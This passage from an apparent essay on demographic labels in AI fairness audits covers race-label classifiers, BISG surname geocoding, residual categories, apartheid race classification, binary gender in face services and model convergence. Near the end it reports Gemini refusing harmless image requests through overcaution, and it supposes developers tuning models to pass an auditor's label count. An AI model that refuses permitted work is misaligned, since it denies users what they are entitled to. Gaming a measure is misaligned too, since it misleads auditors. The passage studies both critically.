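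Khan and Fu could not interview the people who had labelled the faces, so they trained an image classifier on 80% of the labelled faces in each collection. They reasoned that each classifier would pick up the labellers' habits, including any unwritten ones. They then gave the same faces to all four classifiers and compared the predicted labels.

| Training collection | Correct on held-out faces from the same collection | Average on the other three |
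|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90% | 72% |
| FairFace | 86% | 81% |
| LAOFIW | 81% | 77% |
| RFW | 93% | 81% |

"Correct" here means only that the classifier's answer matched the collection's label. The classifiers had clearly learned something in common, since random guesses among four labels would be right about a quarter of the time. But each classifier did worse on the other collections than on its own. BFW's classifier matched only 64% of FairFace's labels, perhaps partly because BFW's 20,000 pictures show just 800 people.

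This gap could mean that the labellers followed different rules, or that some classifiers had not been trained on faces like those in the test. To separate the two explanations, Khan and Fu divided each collection into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. On average, classifiers trained on parts of one collection agreed with each other more than the four classifiers trained on different collections, even though each was trained on a third as many faces. LAOFIW was an exception. Khan and Fu concluded that the labelling rules conflicted, but the test does not fully rule out the other explanation, because the three parts of a collection also share its selection of faces.

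### Which faces the classifiers disagreed about

Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa score for more than two raters. They found its absolute size hard to interpret and used it mainly to compare groups. Averaged over the four collections, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White.

In every racial category, there were people about whom the classifiers disagreed across many photographs. BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, so Khan and Fu could calculate how often the four classifiers gave someone their most common label. For instance, a person with 25 photographs receives 100 labels, and if 90 of them are White, the score is 0.9. The pattern suggests that bad lighting or odd angles did not cause the disagreements, since these should have affected many people a little each.

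To find out who these people might be, Khan and Fu manually collected pictures of eight ethnic groups, two from each region associated with a label.

| Ethnic group | Region | Pictures | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 |
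| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | Southeast Asia | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 |

In each region, the classifiers agreed much more about one group than about the other. Prototype theory predicts this pattern if the labellers had a typical face in mind for each race. The pattern also changes how we should interpret the high score for Black faces. Khan and Fu argue that the collections contained a narrow range of Black people, so the classifiers agreed about Gambians but not about Ethiopians.

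The samples are small and include athletes, politicians, people at festivals and people in travel photographs, who may not look typical of their groups. The classifiers are also old. The experiment is still good evidence about the labels, because a better classifier would learn the same labels more accurately. An auditor who finds that a system works equally well for "Asian" faces in one collection cannot assume the same for "Asian" faces in another.

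### Guessing race from a surname and an address

When there is no photograph, American auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from a surname and an address. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of each surname with census figures on where members of each group live. Imana and colleagues list studies that applied BISG to lending, health care and tax audits.

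Suppose that 50% of people with a certain surname are White, 40% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 10 of every million White people in the country, 45 of every million Black people and 20 of every million others. For each group, the auditor multiplies the surname figure by the neighbourhood figure, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 100%.

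| Group | Share of surname | Group members in neighbourhood, per million | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 20% |
| Black | 0.40 | 45 | 18 | 72% |
| Other | 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 8% |

In symbols, the probability of race *r* given surname *s* and neighbourhood *g* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*′)

where the sum runs over all the groups *r*′. From the surname alone, the person is most likely White. The address changes the best guess to Black, but if the estimate is right, 28 of every 100 people with this surname in this neighbourhood are not Black.

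The multiplication assumes that, within a racial group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. This assumption is less plausible when the labels are broad. Patel and Nguyen are both common surnames among Asian Americans, but Patels are mostly Indian and Nguyens mostly Vietnamese, and the two communities often live in different places. The method also takes its categories from the census, and its tables would gradually go out of date if the Census Bureau stopped asking everyone about race.

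### Turning probabilities into labels

BISG produces probabilities, but many users want one label per person, so they choose the most likely group. This causes errors even when the probabilities are right. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of belonging to group A and a 40% chance of belonging to group B, about 40 of them belong to B, but this rule labels all 100 as A.

| Rule | Labelled A | Labelled B | Unlabelled | Expected correct labels |
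|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most likely group | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Label only if at least 80% sure | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Draw at random, with 60% odds of A | About 60 | About 40 | 0 | 52 |

The random draw gets the totals right but makes more mistakes about individuals, because it labels each person correctly with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the auditor needs only the size of each group, adding up the probabilities gives 60 and 40 without labelling anyone.

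Dong and colleagues found this error in a commercial file of 261 million American voters from TargetSmart, which gave most voters the label of their most likely group. In North Carolina, the share of voters labelled African American was 28.2% lower than the share who described themselves that way. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this shortfall, and rounding them to a single label accounted for the other 11.9.

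Rounding tends to favour whichever group is largest. It reduced the count of voters of colour in every state except Hawaii, where Asian voters are the largest group, and New Mexico. It raised the count in Washington, DC, where African Americans are the largest group. Labelling only the voters whose group was fairly certain made the undercount worse, because the model's predictions for members of minorities were seldom that certain.

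A better model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dong and colleagues prove that rounding can distort the totals even when the probabilities are as accurate as the data allow, unless the model can identify everyone's group with certainty. They propose choosing all the labels together so as to maximise

*γ* × (average probability of the chosen labels) + (1 − *γ*) × (fit to the expected totals)

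where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much individual accuracy matters compared with the totals. The fit is zero when the totals match exactly, and it becomes more negative as they diverge.

Matching the totals can reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose that 50 people have an 80% chance of belonging to A and another 50 have a 40% chance. The expected number in A is 40 + 20 = 60. Assigning each person to their most likely group puts 50 people in A, and 70 of the 100 labels are right on average. Labelling ten more people A matches the expected total, and 68 labels are right on average. On the voter data, Dong and colleagues removed the rounding error with a negligible loss of accuracy.

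Unless the auditor knows the true totals from another source, this method reproduces the model's errors, which accounted for most of the North Carolina shortfall. It may also give two people with identical data different labels, which is acceptable for counting but hard to defend if the label affects how someone treats them.

### What wrong labels do to an audit

Mislabelling usually makes a gap between groups look smaller, because each labelled group contains members of the other. Suppose a platform shows a job advertisement to 20% of Black users and 30% of White users. If 30% of the users labelled Black are really White, and 10% of those labelled White are really Black, the measured rates are

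- Labelled Black: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 30% = 23%
- Labelled White: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%

The gap falls from ten percentage points to six. In general, if *a* and *b* are the shares of wrong labels in the two labelled groups, the measured gap is (1 − *a* − *b*) times the true gap, as long as mislabelled people see the advertisement as often as others in their real group.

Imana and colleagues studied how labelling errors affect audits that use paired advertisements. The auditor runs two advertisements at the same time for the same audience, such as one for a job that mostly men do and one for a job that mostly women do. If the platform shows them to different mixes of people, differences in who was online can't explain it. The researchers used simulated advertisements, so they knew the true bias. Audits that ignored labelling errors sometimes missed the bias, especially when the bias or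 the sample was small. Adjusting for known error rates recovered the bias, even though the auditor saw only group totals.

Labelling errors can also exaggerate a gap, as Dong and colleagues note in citing two earlier studies where inaccurate inference had this effect. This could happen if lenders charge more in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Because BISG relies on addresses, it would identify the Black borrowers who live there but miss many who live elsewhere and pay less.

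In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested inferred labels against the self-descriptions of Uber users who had agreed to share them for research. According to Imana and colleagues' summary, estimates of racial disparities based on the inferred labels were significantly wrong, sometimes too large and sometimes too small, but could still help show which group was worse off.

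This makes inferred labels more useful for detecting a problem than for correcting it. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* describes tests of a LinkedIn algorithm that reorders candidates so that each group's share near the top matches its share of the whole pool. When the researchers used inferred labels, the rankings were often much closer to the original unfair order than to the best fair one. Some groups were at a disadvantage only after the correction.

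Meta has nevertheless used BISG to correct ad delivery. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it estimates the racial mix of the people who see housing, job and credit advertisements, and adjusts delivery accordingly. Meta acknowledges that BISG misclassifies people, but Imana and colleagues could not tell whether its system accounts for these errors.

### Models as labellers

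An auditor with thousands of generated images may also use a model to label them. Khan and Fu's experiment suggests that a classifier trained on labelled faces estimates which label its labellers would have given each face, so its results reflect their ideas of what is typical of each category as well as the categories themselves.

The mistakes can look like bias in the system being audited. The name and face tools tested in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* tended to label members of minorities as White, and DeepFace, the face tool, also tended to label women as men. An auditor who used DeepFace on a balanced set of images would therefore count too many White men. These tools date from 2021 or earlier, and current models may be far more accurate. But Majumdar and colleagues' 2025 detectors were still unevenly accurate on text.

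An auditor who knows the model's error rates can correct for them. Suppose people look at a sample of the images and find that the model labels as Latino 60% of the faces they see as Latino and 1% of the others. If the true share of Latino faces is *p*, the model will label a share *q* = 0.60*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) as Latino. When *q* is 4%, *p* is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 5.1%. The correction works only if the sample resembles the rest of the images. For generated faces, it also brings the figure closer to what human viewers see.

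Labelling models, like human raters, can agree closely and still be wrong. Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed most about the groups that seemed to fit a racial stereotype. If a generator draws every Black person with much the same face, its pictures will be easy to label, and the models will agree partly because of the lack of variety that the auditor should be looking for.

### Choosing a label that fits the question

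Perceived race can be more useful than self-described race for measuring discrimination. Khan and Fu cite Hanna and colleagues' point that people are affected by the race others believe them to be. Airbnb, for example, had people judge the race of its users from their names and photographs to measure discrimination on its platform. A host who turns away a guest may have seen only the name and photograph, so the host's impression matters more than how the guest identifies. Relying on self-description could hide discrimination if hosts reject people who look Black to them but identify as something else.

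The right label depends on how the harm would come about.

| Question | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| Do hosts reject guests who seem Black? | Race as people perceive it from the guest's name and photograph |
| Does hiring software select fewer applicants who identify as Black? | The applicants' self-descriptions |
| Does a face recogniser fail more often on dark skin? | Skin tone |
| Do viewers see mostly White doctors in generated pictures? | Race as a varied group of viewers perceives it |
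| Do those pictures match the real profession? | Perceived race, in the pictures and in photographs of real doctors |

Auditors could fix the mismatch between perceived and self-reported race in the doctor audits by having the same raters label a random sample of photographs of real doctors. The raters' habits would then affect both sides of the comparison. The result would still describe only how doctors look to those raters, and could not show whether Latino doctors would feel that the audited pictures represented them.

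Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses a person's surname and address to estimate how they would describe their race on the census. It doesn't estimate what race a recruiter would assume on reading the name. A Black applicant named Miller may face no discrimination from a recruiter who sees only the surname, but may face a good deal at the interview. An auditor who wants to study the recruiter's reaction should ask people what race they associate with the name.

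## People who fit no category, and what misfit costs them

Surname tables and face classifiers can return only the groups on their lists. Someone who belongs to none of these groups is given the nearest label, put in a category such as "other", or left out of the count. Bowker and Star call a catch-all such as "other" a residual category. They use the term torque for the twisting of a person's life when an imposed category does not fit it. Residual categories and torque can occur together, but a person can be classified as "other" for years without noticing, and most of the people who suffered in Bowker and Star's main example of torque had no residual category available to them.

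### What ends up under "other"

In *Enacting silence* (2007), Star and Bowker define residual categories as those "which cannot be formally represented within a given classification system". Most systems still have a box for what they cannot represent. Bowker and Star also call these boxes "garbage categories", where people put things they do not know what to do with.

Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, lists ten such labels from forms and databases. She doesn't group them, but they seem to have different causes.

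| Cause | Labels on Star's list |
|---|---|
| The scheme has no suitable box | None of the above; not elsewhere specified; response outside scope |
| The person gave no answer | Refused to answer; not stated; don't know |
| The coder could not use the answer | Response unidentifiable; incoherent; repeated value; not further defined |

Audits often mix different causes of misfit. Lee and colleagues' label "unable to determine or other" covers both people the rater was unsure how to classify and people whose category wasn't listed. Readers could easily mistake Sutera and colleagues' large "other or unknown" group for people outside the listed races, but it reflects disagreement between raters.

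A single label can cover very different people. Star points out that an "incoherent" answer may come from someone with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of a minority language, or someone tired of surveys. People may refuse to answer because they are afraid of whoever is asking or don't see the point of the question.

People can end up in a residual category because there are few like them. Star quotes the rules of the official Australian and New Zealand list of occupations, which had 77 categories for jobs "not elsewhere classified". Statisticians put a job in one of these if too few people held it. Star notes that this rule makes "Prime Minister" an insignificant leftover, and a similar rule for diseases would hide a case of bubonic plague. New York's rule that lets auditors leave small groups out of the impact ratios can hide important cases in the same way.

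Stigma can also have this effect. An early name for AIDS was "gay-related immune deficiency". Patients who were not gay men, such as transfusion recipients, remained puzzling exceptions for several years. Star adds that most health officials took years to acknowledge that bisexual men were infecting their wives and girlfriends.

Star argues that a person or thing is residual only in relation to some set of questions. The same group can therefore be residual in one scheme but not in another. Atheists, for example, were residual in Görge and colleagues' word lists but not in Baker & Taylor's library tool.

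People who fit no category are hardest to find when they have been counted in an ordinary one. Star met a homeless man in San Diego who had a prescription for HIV drugs and sold them to buy food. The statistics recorded him as a patient receiving treatment. A non-binary person whom software labels "female" is similarly hard to find, because the total for women does not show that the label was wrong.

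A large "other" category is useful evidence that the list does not fit the data, as "Some other race" was in the census. A nearly empty one is harder to interpret, because the list may fit well or the coders may have forced doubtful cases into the main categories.

### How coding rules create a residual group

A small example comes from Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*. They gave five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person to match each one. The models also had to state each person's gender, race, religion and other details, with no fixed list of answers to choose from. To count the answers, the researchers sorted them into a short list of categories.

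Their rules put "genderfluid" and "non-conforming" under "non-binary", but put "genderqueer", "gender-neutral" and anything unexpected under "other". They say they wanted to merge variant spellings and synonyms and to stop rare labels from distorting the statistics. These aims are reasonable, but they do not explain why "genderqueer" belongs under "other". Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, note that people often use "non-binary" as an umbrella term, which may include "genderqueer".

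The choice hardly matters here. About 29% of the people GPT-4o generated were non-binary and only 0.4% were "other", so moving every "genderqueer" answer from "other" to non-binary would raise the non-binary share by less than half a percentage point.

The same rules do more damage to the results on religion. Christians, agnostics and atheists have their own categories, while Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus all go under "other". With the original questionnaires, GPT-4o's share of "other" was 2.3%. A reader cannot tell from this figure that none of the people generated by the models were Muslim. Amidei and colleagues report this, one of the study's more striking results, in their text.

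The results on race are worse still. The researchers altered some questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers then changed sharply:

| Race | Original questionnaires | Highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 6% |
| Asian | 35% | 12% |
| Other | 3% | 82% |

"Other" covers every remaining or ambiguous answer. The model may have described people of mixed race, Native Americans, or people whose race it left vague. Either of the first two would suggest that it associated a minority with antisocial traits, but vague answers might only mean that it avoided the question. Since 82% of the answers are in this category, the figures show that the model's behaviour changed but little about how.

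### Race classification under apartheid

Bowker and Star develop the idea of torque most fully in their chapter on South Africa. The National Party came to power there in 1948 and in 1950 passed the Population Registration Act and the Group Areas Act. Under these laws, officials classified everyone by race, and a person's race determined where they could live and work. Other laws tied race to voting, schooling, transport and sex, and ambulances were also segregated.

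In Bowker and Star's account, the apartheid scheme had four basic groups: Europeans, "Asiatics", "coloureds" (the official term for people of mixed race) and "natives" or "Bantu", meaning black Africans. Officials first classified people using the 1951 census returns, but the director of the census could later change a classification that seemed wrong. Anyone who objected had thirty days to appeal to a local board, and could then appeal to the Supreme Court if they could afford it.

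The law required every person to belong clearly to one group. But the boards had no scientific test for this, and at first they ruled out using descent. Bowker and Star think this was because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable black ancestry. The boards relied instead on "appearance and general acceptance and repute". If a board couldn't tell by looking whether a person was white, it asked whether other people accepted them as white.

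Officials examined people's profiles, cheekbones and hair. Some felt people's earlobes, because of a belief that black Africans had softer ones, or asked whether they ate porridge and slept in a bed. In the "pencil test", an official put a pencil in a person's hair, and if it stayed there, the person could not be classified as "coloured". Investigations took about twelve minutes on average, and people further back in the queue could hear the questions.

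About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. By May 1956 officials had dealt with 18,469 cases in which someone objected to a person's claimed race. They classified 1,182 of these people as white, 9,642 as coloured and 7,645 as Bantu. In 1984 they reclassified 795 people, 518 of them from coloured to white.

The average wait for an appeal was fourteen months. In the meantime, a child classified as coloured could not attend a white school, and if she went to a coloured school, the board could use this as evidence that she was coloured. Some families chose correspondence courses instead. One girl in Cape Town studied this way for eight years, while her elder sister had to postpone marrying a white man. The family won their appeal after a stranger who had read about them in a newspaper lent them the money for it.

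Sandra Laing grew up with white parents. Other children teased her about her brown skin, and she once tried to scrub it off with scouring powder. In 1966, when she was ten, officials reclassified her as coloured and her white boarding school expelled her. She could legally keep living with her family only if they registered her as a servant. Her parents would not explain what had happened, and for two years she put on her school uniform in the mornings and waited at home. Her parents appealed as far as the Supreme Court, and officials reclassified her as white, but the parents of white pupils still did not want her in their children's schools. By 1983 she was estranged from her family, lived with a black man, and had applied to be reclassified again so that they could live together legally.

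Some of this would probably have happened without the law, since the parents who rejected Laing judged her by her appearance and ignored her official race. But the law made her expulsion compulsory and classed her as a servant in her own home. Her case also shows that a label may be corrected too late to help.

Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, had a coloured father and a white mother. Officials first classified him as white. Under apartheid they reclassified him as coloured, then changed his classification twice more as he married women of different races and moved to different neighbourhoods. When he was fifty, they classified both him and his Asian wife, Farina, as coloured, his fifth classification, so that the couple could live together with their children.

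Laing was reclassified without having changed, and Wilkinson had to be reclassified as his life changed. Both had trouble because so much else depended on their labels. Different laws could also classify the same person differently. The child of an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area, then be classified as African on an identity card at sixteen and have to leave home.

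The scheme had no official place for people in between, so hospitals and schools improvised. When hospital staff could not decide whether an unconscious woman was European or coloured, they put her alone in a side ward. In Cape Town, several nominally white schools each accepted some children whom the school board described as "slightly coloured". The borderline cases were thus spread out, much as they are in the ICD's "not elsewhere classified" categories, and no single school had enough of them to lose its white status.

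These improvisations also gave people some protection. Families who passed as white depended on officials who preferred not to ask. The South African Institute of Race Relations, a research body, pleaded with the government to let borderline people stay in the group where they felt most at ease. A more exact scheme would have made life harder for many of them.

### Face analysis with two genders

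Commercial face-analysis services in the 2010s also had no gender category for people who were neither male nor female. Scheuerman and colleagues examined ten services that developers could rent to process photographs. Eight classified gender, always with two options, usually "male" and "female". Clarifai offered "masculine" and "feminine" and called the result "gender appearance".

Several services also gave a confidence score, but they still assigned a label when confidence was low. Clarifai rated one picture of a young woman as 0.500002 feminine and 0.49997 masculine. A human rater with that much doubt might have chosen "unable to determine". A developer whose program reads only the label would not know that the two scores were nearly equal.

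Scheuerman and colleagues collected 2,450 photographs from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. They ran the photographs through four services, from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft, and checked the results against the hashtags.

| Hashtag | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% (Clarifai) | 100% (Microsoft) |
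| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% (Amazon) | 99.4% (Microsoft) |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% (Clarifai) | 94.3% (IBM) |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% (Amazon) | 76.0% (Clarifai) |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are true by definition, because no service could return a correct answer. Better training data would not change them, though it might well reduce the errors for trans men and women, which varied widely between services.

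An earlier audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that such services misgendered darker-skinned women most often, which led many people to ask for more varied training images. Os Keyes (2018) reviewed academic papers on automatic gender recognition and criticised the task itself. According to Scheuerman and colleagues' summary, Keyes argued that it inherently excludes trans people because it relies on physical features to determine gender.

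Hashtags are imperfect evidence of gender. Many posts carried several, some of the people under #man may be trans, and people who post under #transman may not look like trans men in general. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They also created residual groups of their own when they started with more than twenty terms that people use for their gender and kept seven, partly by popularity. As a result, the test gives no separate results for people who call themselves bigender or demigirls.

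Vendors have since taken different approaches. In 2020 Google replaced labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image-labelling service, and IBM announced that it was leaving the general-purpose facial recognition business. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender classification from its face service. Amazon kept a male-or-female result but warned customers in its documentation that the result reflects appearance and that they should not use it to determine someone's gender identity. Developers can now also ask a general-purpose AI model to describe a face, and because they choose the options in the request, they can bring back the old scheme by asking for "male or female".

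These changes mostly removed or explained the label, and did not add a third option. *Fairness through Feedback*, a 2025 paper on misgendering by such software, criticizes proposed repairs for still overlooking self-identification and describes none that focuses on the relationship between the person and the system.

A third gender option could make matters worse. Scheuerman and colleagues warn against training software to recognise trans people, because a hostile government could use it to find them. As in South Africa, being hard to classify can be safer than having a category. Scheuerman and colleagues also doubt that anyone can see a person's gender in a photograph. If they are right, a "non-binary" label would only be a guess about who looks non-binary. But removing gender labels altogether makes it harder for developers to check whether their products treat women and men equally.

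### What an auditor can do with misfits

An auditor can drop people who fit none of the listed categories, merge them with a larger group, guess a label for them, or report them separately. The Instagram figures show how much this choice can matter. The table averages accuracy across the four services and weights each hashtag equally. For guessed labels, it assumes that raters label every agender, genderqueer and non-binary person "male" or "female" by appearance, and that the services agree with the raters 90% of the time.

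| Treatment | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test only #man and #woman | 98% |
| Drop the three groups that have no possible correct answer | 88% |
| Drop those three, and merge trans people with other men and women | 93% for women, 84% for men |
| Guess "male" or "female" for the three groups | 89% |
| Keep all seven groups and count impossible answers as errors | 51% |

All of these figures describe the same software. Auditors can justify dropping people if they disclose it and limit their conclusion to the people who remain. But readers will usually take "98% accurate" to mean 98% of everyone unless they know who was left out.

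Merging hides less in this table than it would in practice, because half of the merged women are trans women. If trans women were 1% of the women in a sample, the merged accuracy would be 98.2%, compared with 98.3% without them, so the service's errors for trans women would barely change the published figure. An auditor can score trans men as men and trans women as women, which respects how most of them describe themselves, and still report each group's results separately. Scheuerman and colleagues did this, reporting results for each hashtag.

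Guessing is probably the worst choice here. It raises the reported accuracy from 88% to 89%, although the service is wrong about every person the auditor has added. The comparison measures whether the auditor's guess matches the service's label, so it counts a mistake they share as a success. A guess is more defensible when the question is about appearance, as it was for Airbnb.

Separate reporting gives the most information, but results for small groups are noisy and can compromise privacy. With only 20 trans people in a test, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. If a published table includes only two non-binary people, their colleagues may be able to identify them.

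However, an auditor can identify some failures without a large sample. Star contrasts statistical surveys with systems that watch for single important events, such as an earthquake or one case of a contagious disease. An auditor can treat a missing option as an event of this kind. If a service's documentation lists only two genders, the service will misclassify every non-binary person, and the auditor doesn't need to test more faces to establish this. The auditor still needs a sample to estimate how often the service fails for people it could have classified correctly.

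Auditors should also add up the number of people they drop at each step. An audit may drop a few people because their images are unclear, a few because raters disagree and a few because the reference data has gaps. Each loss looks minor, and the total goes unreported. The Cape Town schools kept their borderline pupils inconspicuous in much the same way.

### Whether torque applies to audit labels

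Most audit labels attach to a generated face, a library book, a test question or an anonymous record, unlike the racial label on an apartheid-era South African identity card. A genderqueer character invented by a language model loses nothing when a researcher codes the character as "other". Real people may be worse off if the research is misleading, but the label is not used to classify them at school or work, and most of them will never hear of it.

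Bowker and Star call apartheid an extreme example. They include it because many information systems also attach categories to people, usually with much less at stake. Their description of apartheid suggests what to look for in milder cases. People had no control over the categories, which were "tightly coupled with their every movement", and almost everything they did was subject to some classification. So torque seems to require a label that attaches to a particular person, that other decisions depend on, that the person cannot easily change, and that lasts long enough to conflict with the rest of their life.

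AI labels could sometimes meet this description, for three reasons. A label can determine whose writing a model is trained on, as when the C4 word filter removed pages by gay writers. It can also determine which failures a developer notices and fixes. Finally, a product can misgender someone.

The first of these is a real harm, but "residual category", or simply "exclusion", describes it better than "torque". The filter left people out by removing pages. It did not give any writer a category to live under, and a gay writer whose page it removed could go on living exactly as before.

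In the New York hiring example, an auditor could leave out the Native American applicants, whom the tool rarely selected. Repeated rejections can damage a person's life, but the hiring tool causes that damage, and might do so without using any racial label. The omission leaves the employer unaware of a problem it might otherwise repair. If the applicants knew their race and stated it correctly, the category fits them well, and their difficulty is that the auditor did not count it.

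Misgendering by a product comes closest to what Bowker and Star had in mind, because the product applies an ill-fitting category to a particular person. Scheuerman and colleagues use the term for this. They imagine software that controls entry to toilets or flags travellers at airports, and the services they tested misclassified trans men about 30% of the time.

The harm could build up if many products rent the same service. Suppose trans men each use ten products, and each product misreads 30% of them. If the products make independent errors, about 97% of trans men will be misread by at least one product (1 − 0.7¹⁰), but only about six in a million by all ten (0.3¹⁰). If all ten products use one service that always gives the same face the same answer, 30% will be misread by all ten and 70% by none. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the errors fall repeatedly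 on the same people, who can't escape them by changing products, and this is much closer to torque than an occasional mistake is.

The evidence that this has happened is thin. The Instagram users in the study never saw what the services returned. One trans woman had written about spending an hour getting ready and then being called "sir" in a shop, and three services also misgendered her photograph. Misgendering distresses her and software could misgender her, but a person caused the distress she described. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of how computing researchers handle gender, cites a study in which trans and other gender-nonconforming people felt that such systems do harm by assigning them a gender against their will. Scheuerman and colleagues describe that study as interviews about how such software might affect people's safety, liberty and emotional wellbeing. The participants'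 informed expectations deserve weight, but they don't show what a deployed product did to someone over months or years.

| Label | Who or what it attaches to | What depends on it | Is it torque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race under apartheid | A person, for life unless an appeal succeeds | Home, school, work, marriage | Yes |
| Gender in a product that controls access or services | A person, each time they use it | Entry, or how staff and software treat them | Yes, if the error recurs and the person cannot correct it |
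| Gender in a product that chooses advertisements | A person, often without their knowledge | Which advertisements they see | Rarely |
| Race in a hiring audit | An applicant's record | Whether anyone notices unfair rejections | Usually not; the main risk is omission |
| Topic or word filter on training data | A page of text | What a model learns | No; it is exclusion |
| Race or gender of a generated face | An image | A percentage in a report | Only as a metaphor |

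If every poor fit counts as torque, the word no longer distinguishes Sandra Laing's childhood from an untidy table, and readers may dismiss the serious cases along with the trivial ones. The metaphor can also lead to the wrong remedy, because a person whose label controls access needs a quick way to correct the label or get in without it, while a group left out of an audit needs the auditor to count it.

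An auditor cannot tell from accuracy figures alone whether a deployed system causes torque, because two people may be misgendered equally often and only one of them may stop using a service she needs. The auditor would have to follow people who use the product and find out what they tried to do, how often the label got in their way, and how long it took them to have it changed. Bowker and Star could describe torque in South Africa because journalists and the Institute of Race Relations had recorded these things.

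## When people and models are shaped to match the categories

South African officials gave Vic Wilkinson five successive racial classifications as his marriages and addresses changed. They changed the label to fit his life, but people can also keep a category and change whatever it describes. Bowker and Star use the word "convergence" for the process by which a category and what it describes come to match. In AI, a developer could change a model until its outputs match an auditor's labels without making it any better at portraying the people those labels stand for.

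### Convergence

Bowker and Star imagine a health system that classifies every disease by its physical signs. Its doctors record only those signs and offer only physical treatments. In this system, schizophrenia can only result from a chemical imbalance in the brain, because nobody records anything that could suggest another cause. The scheme succeeds by "changing the world such that the system's description of reality becomes true". The argument leaves open whether schizophrenia does have another cause.

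Sometimes people make a record fit the categories without changing the person it describes. Bowker and Star tell of an American academic whose health insurance paid for some sessions with her psychoanalyst each year if the analyst reported a diagnosis. She and the analyst discussed which diagnosis would sound serious and long-term but do no harm if it leaked. They chose obsessive-compulsive, reasoning that no university would penalise an academic for that.

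Star, Bowker and Neumann (1997), in *Transparency At Different Levels of Scale*, call convergence a "double process", in which information tools and the groups that use them shape each other. They drew on interviews and focus groups with 38 research scientists and students. Senior researchers rarely searched, because colleagues, journals and review work brought them what they needed. Undergraduates were lost, and one asked for "any five references". A student who stays in a field gradually learns to want the kind of information the field supplies. But a close fit also hides what it leaves out. One researcher relied almost entirely on her contacts and subscriptions, and said she would probably never know if they had gaps.

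### How looping differs

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a related process called the looping effect. People change when they learn how experts have classified them or notice that others treat them differently, and the experts then have to revise the classification. Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality. Early patients in the American wave of diagnoses had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17, and doctors came to expect that many.

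Looping depends on how the people described react and tends to unsettle a category, while convergence can happen without any reaction from them and tends to make the category harder to question. Retraining a model to improve its score is closer to convergence, because the developer is the one reacting. Looping would occur if, for example, young gay men read a chatbot's stories about gay men and began to describe their own lives in the same terms. That is possible, but finding out would require following the readers over time.

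### From a count to a model

The worry is that when an auditor counts labels and finds too few women, the developer will adjust the model until the count looks right. The model would then learn to produce whatever makes a rater tick "woman" without learning how women differ from each other.

Auditors count labels, as the audits of doctor images show, and developers have changed the mix of people in their models' outputs. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 meant to make its pictures of people more diverse when a prompt did not specify race or gender, and Google later did something similar with Gemini. Audits may plausibly have led to these changes, but this is an inference, because neither company said it was aiming at a particular auditor's figures.

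The evidence is weakest for the claim that adjusting a model makes it learn the label instead of the people. Several studies find that models portray groups as more uniform than they are, but attribute this to the training text or to later tuning in general. None compares a model before and after its developer tuned it to pass a count.

### Gemini's soldiers

In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and it drew some as Black or Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also drew American Founding Fathers as people of colour and popes as women, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

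Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the next day that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned the product to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. This tuning did not account for prompts that should clearly not show a range. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google began to restore pictures of people in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers.

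The same adjustment can be right for one prompt and wrong for another. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that the value of variety in a model's outputs depends on the context. Variety in answers to factual questions often means error, but without variety in portrayals of society, some groups disappear or appear only as stereotypes. The prompt "a footballer" should produce a range of people, whereas "a German soldier in 1943" is largely a factual request. An auditor who tested only prompts like "a footballer" would have recorded the adjustment as an improvement.

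The episode is good evidence that a developer adjusted the mix of people in a way that treated race as separable from time and place. It is weak evidence about what the model had learned, because a company can change the mix by adding words to the user's prompt without changing the model.

### The order on "woke AI"

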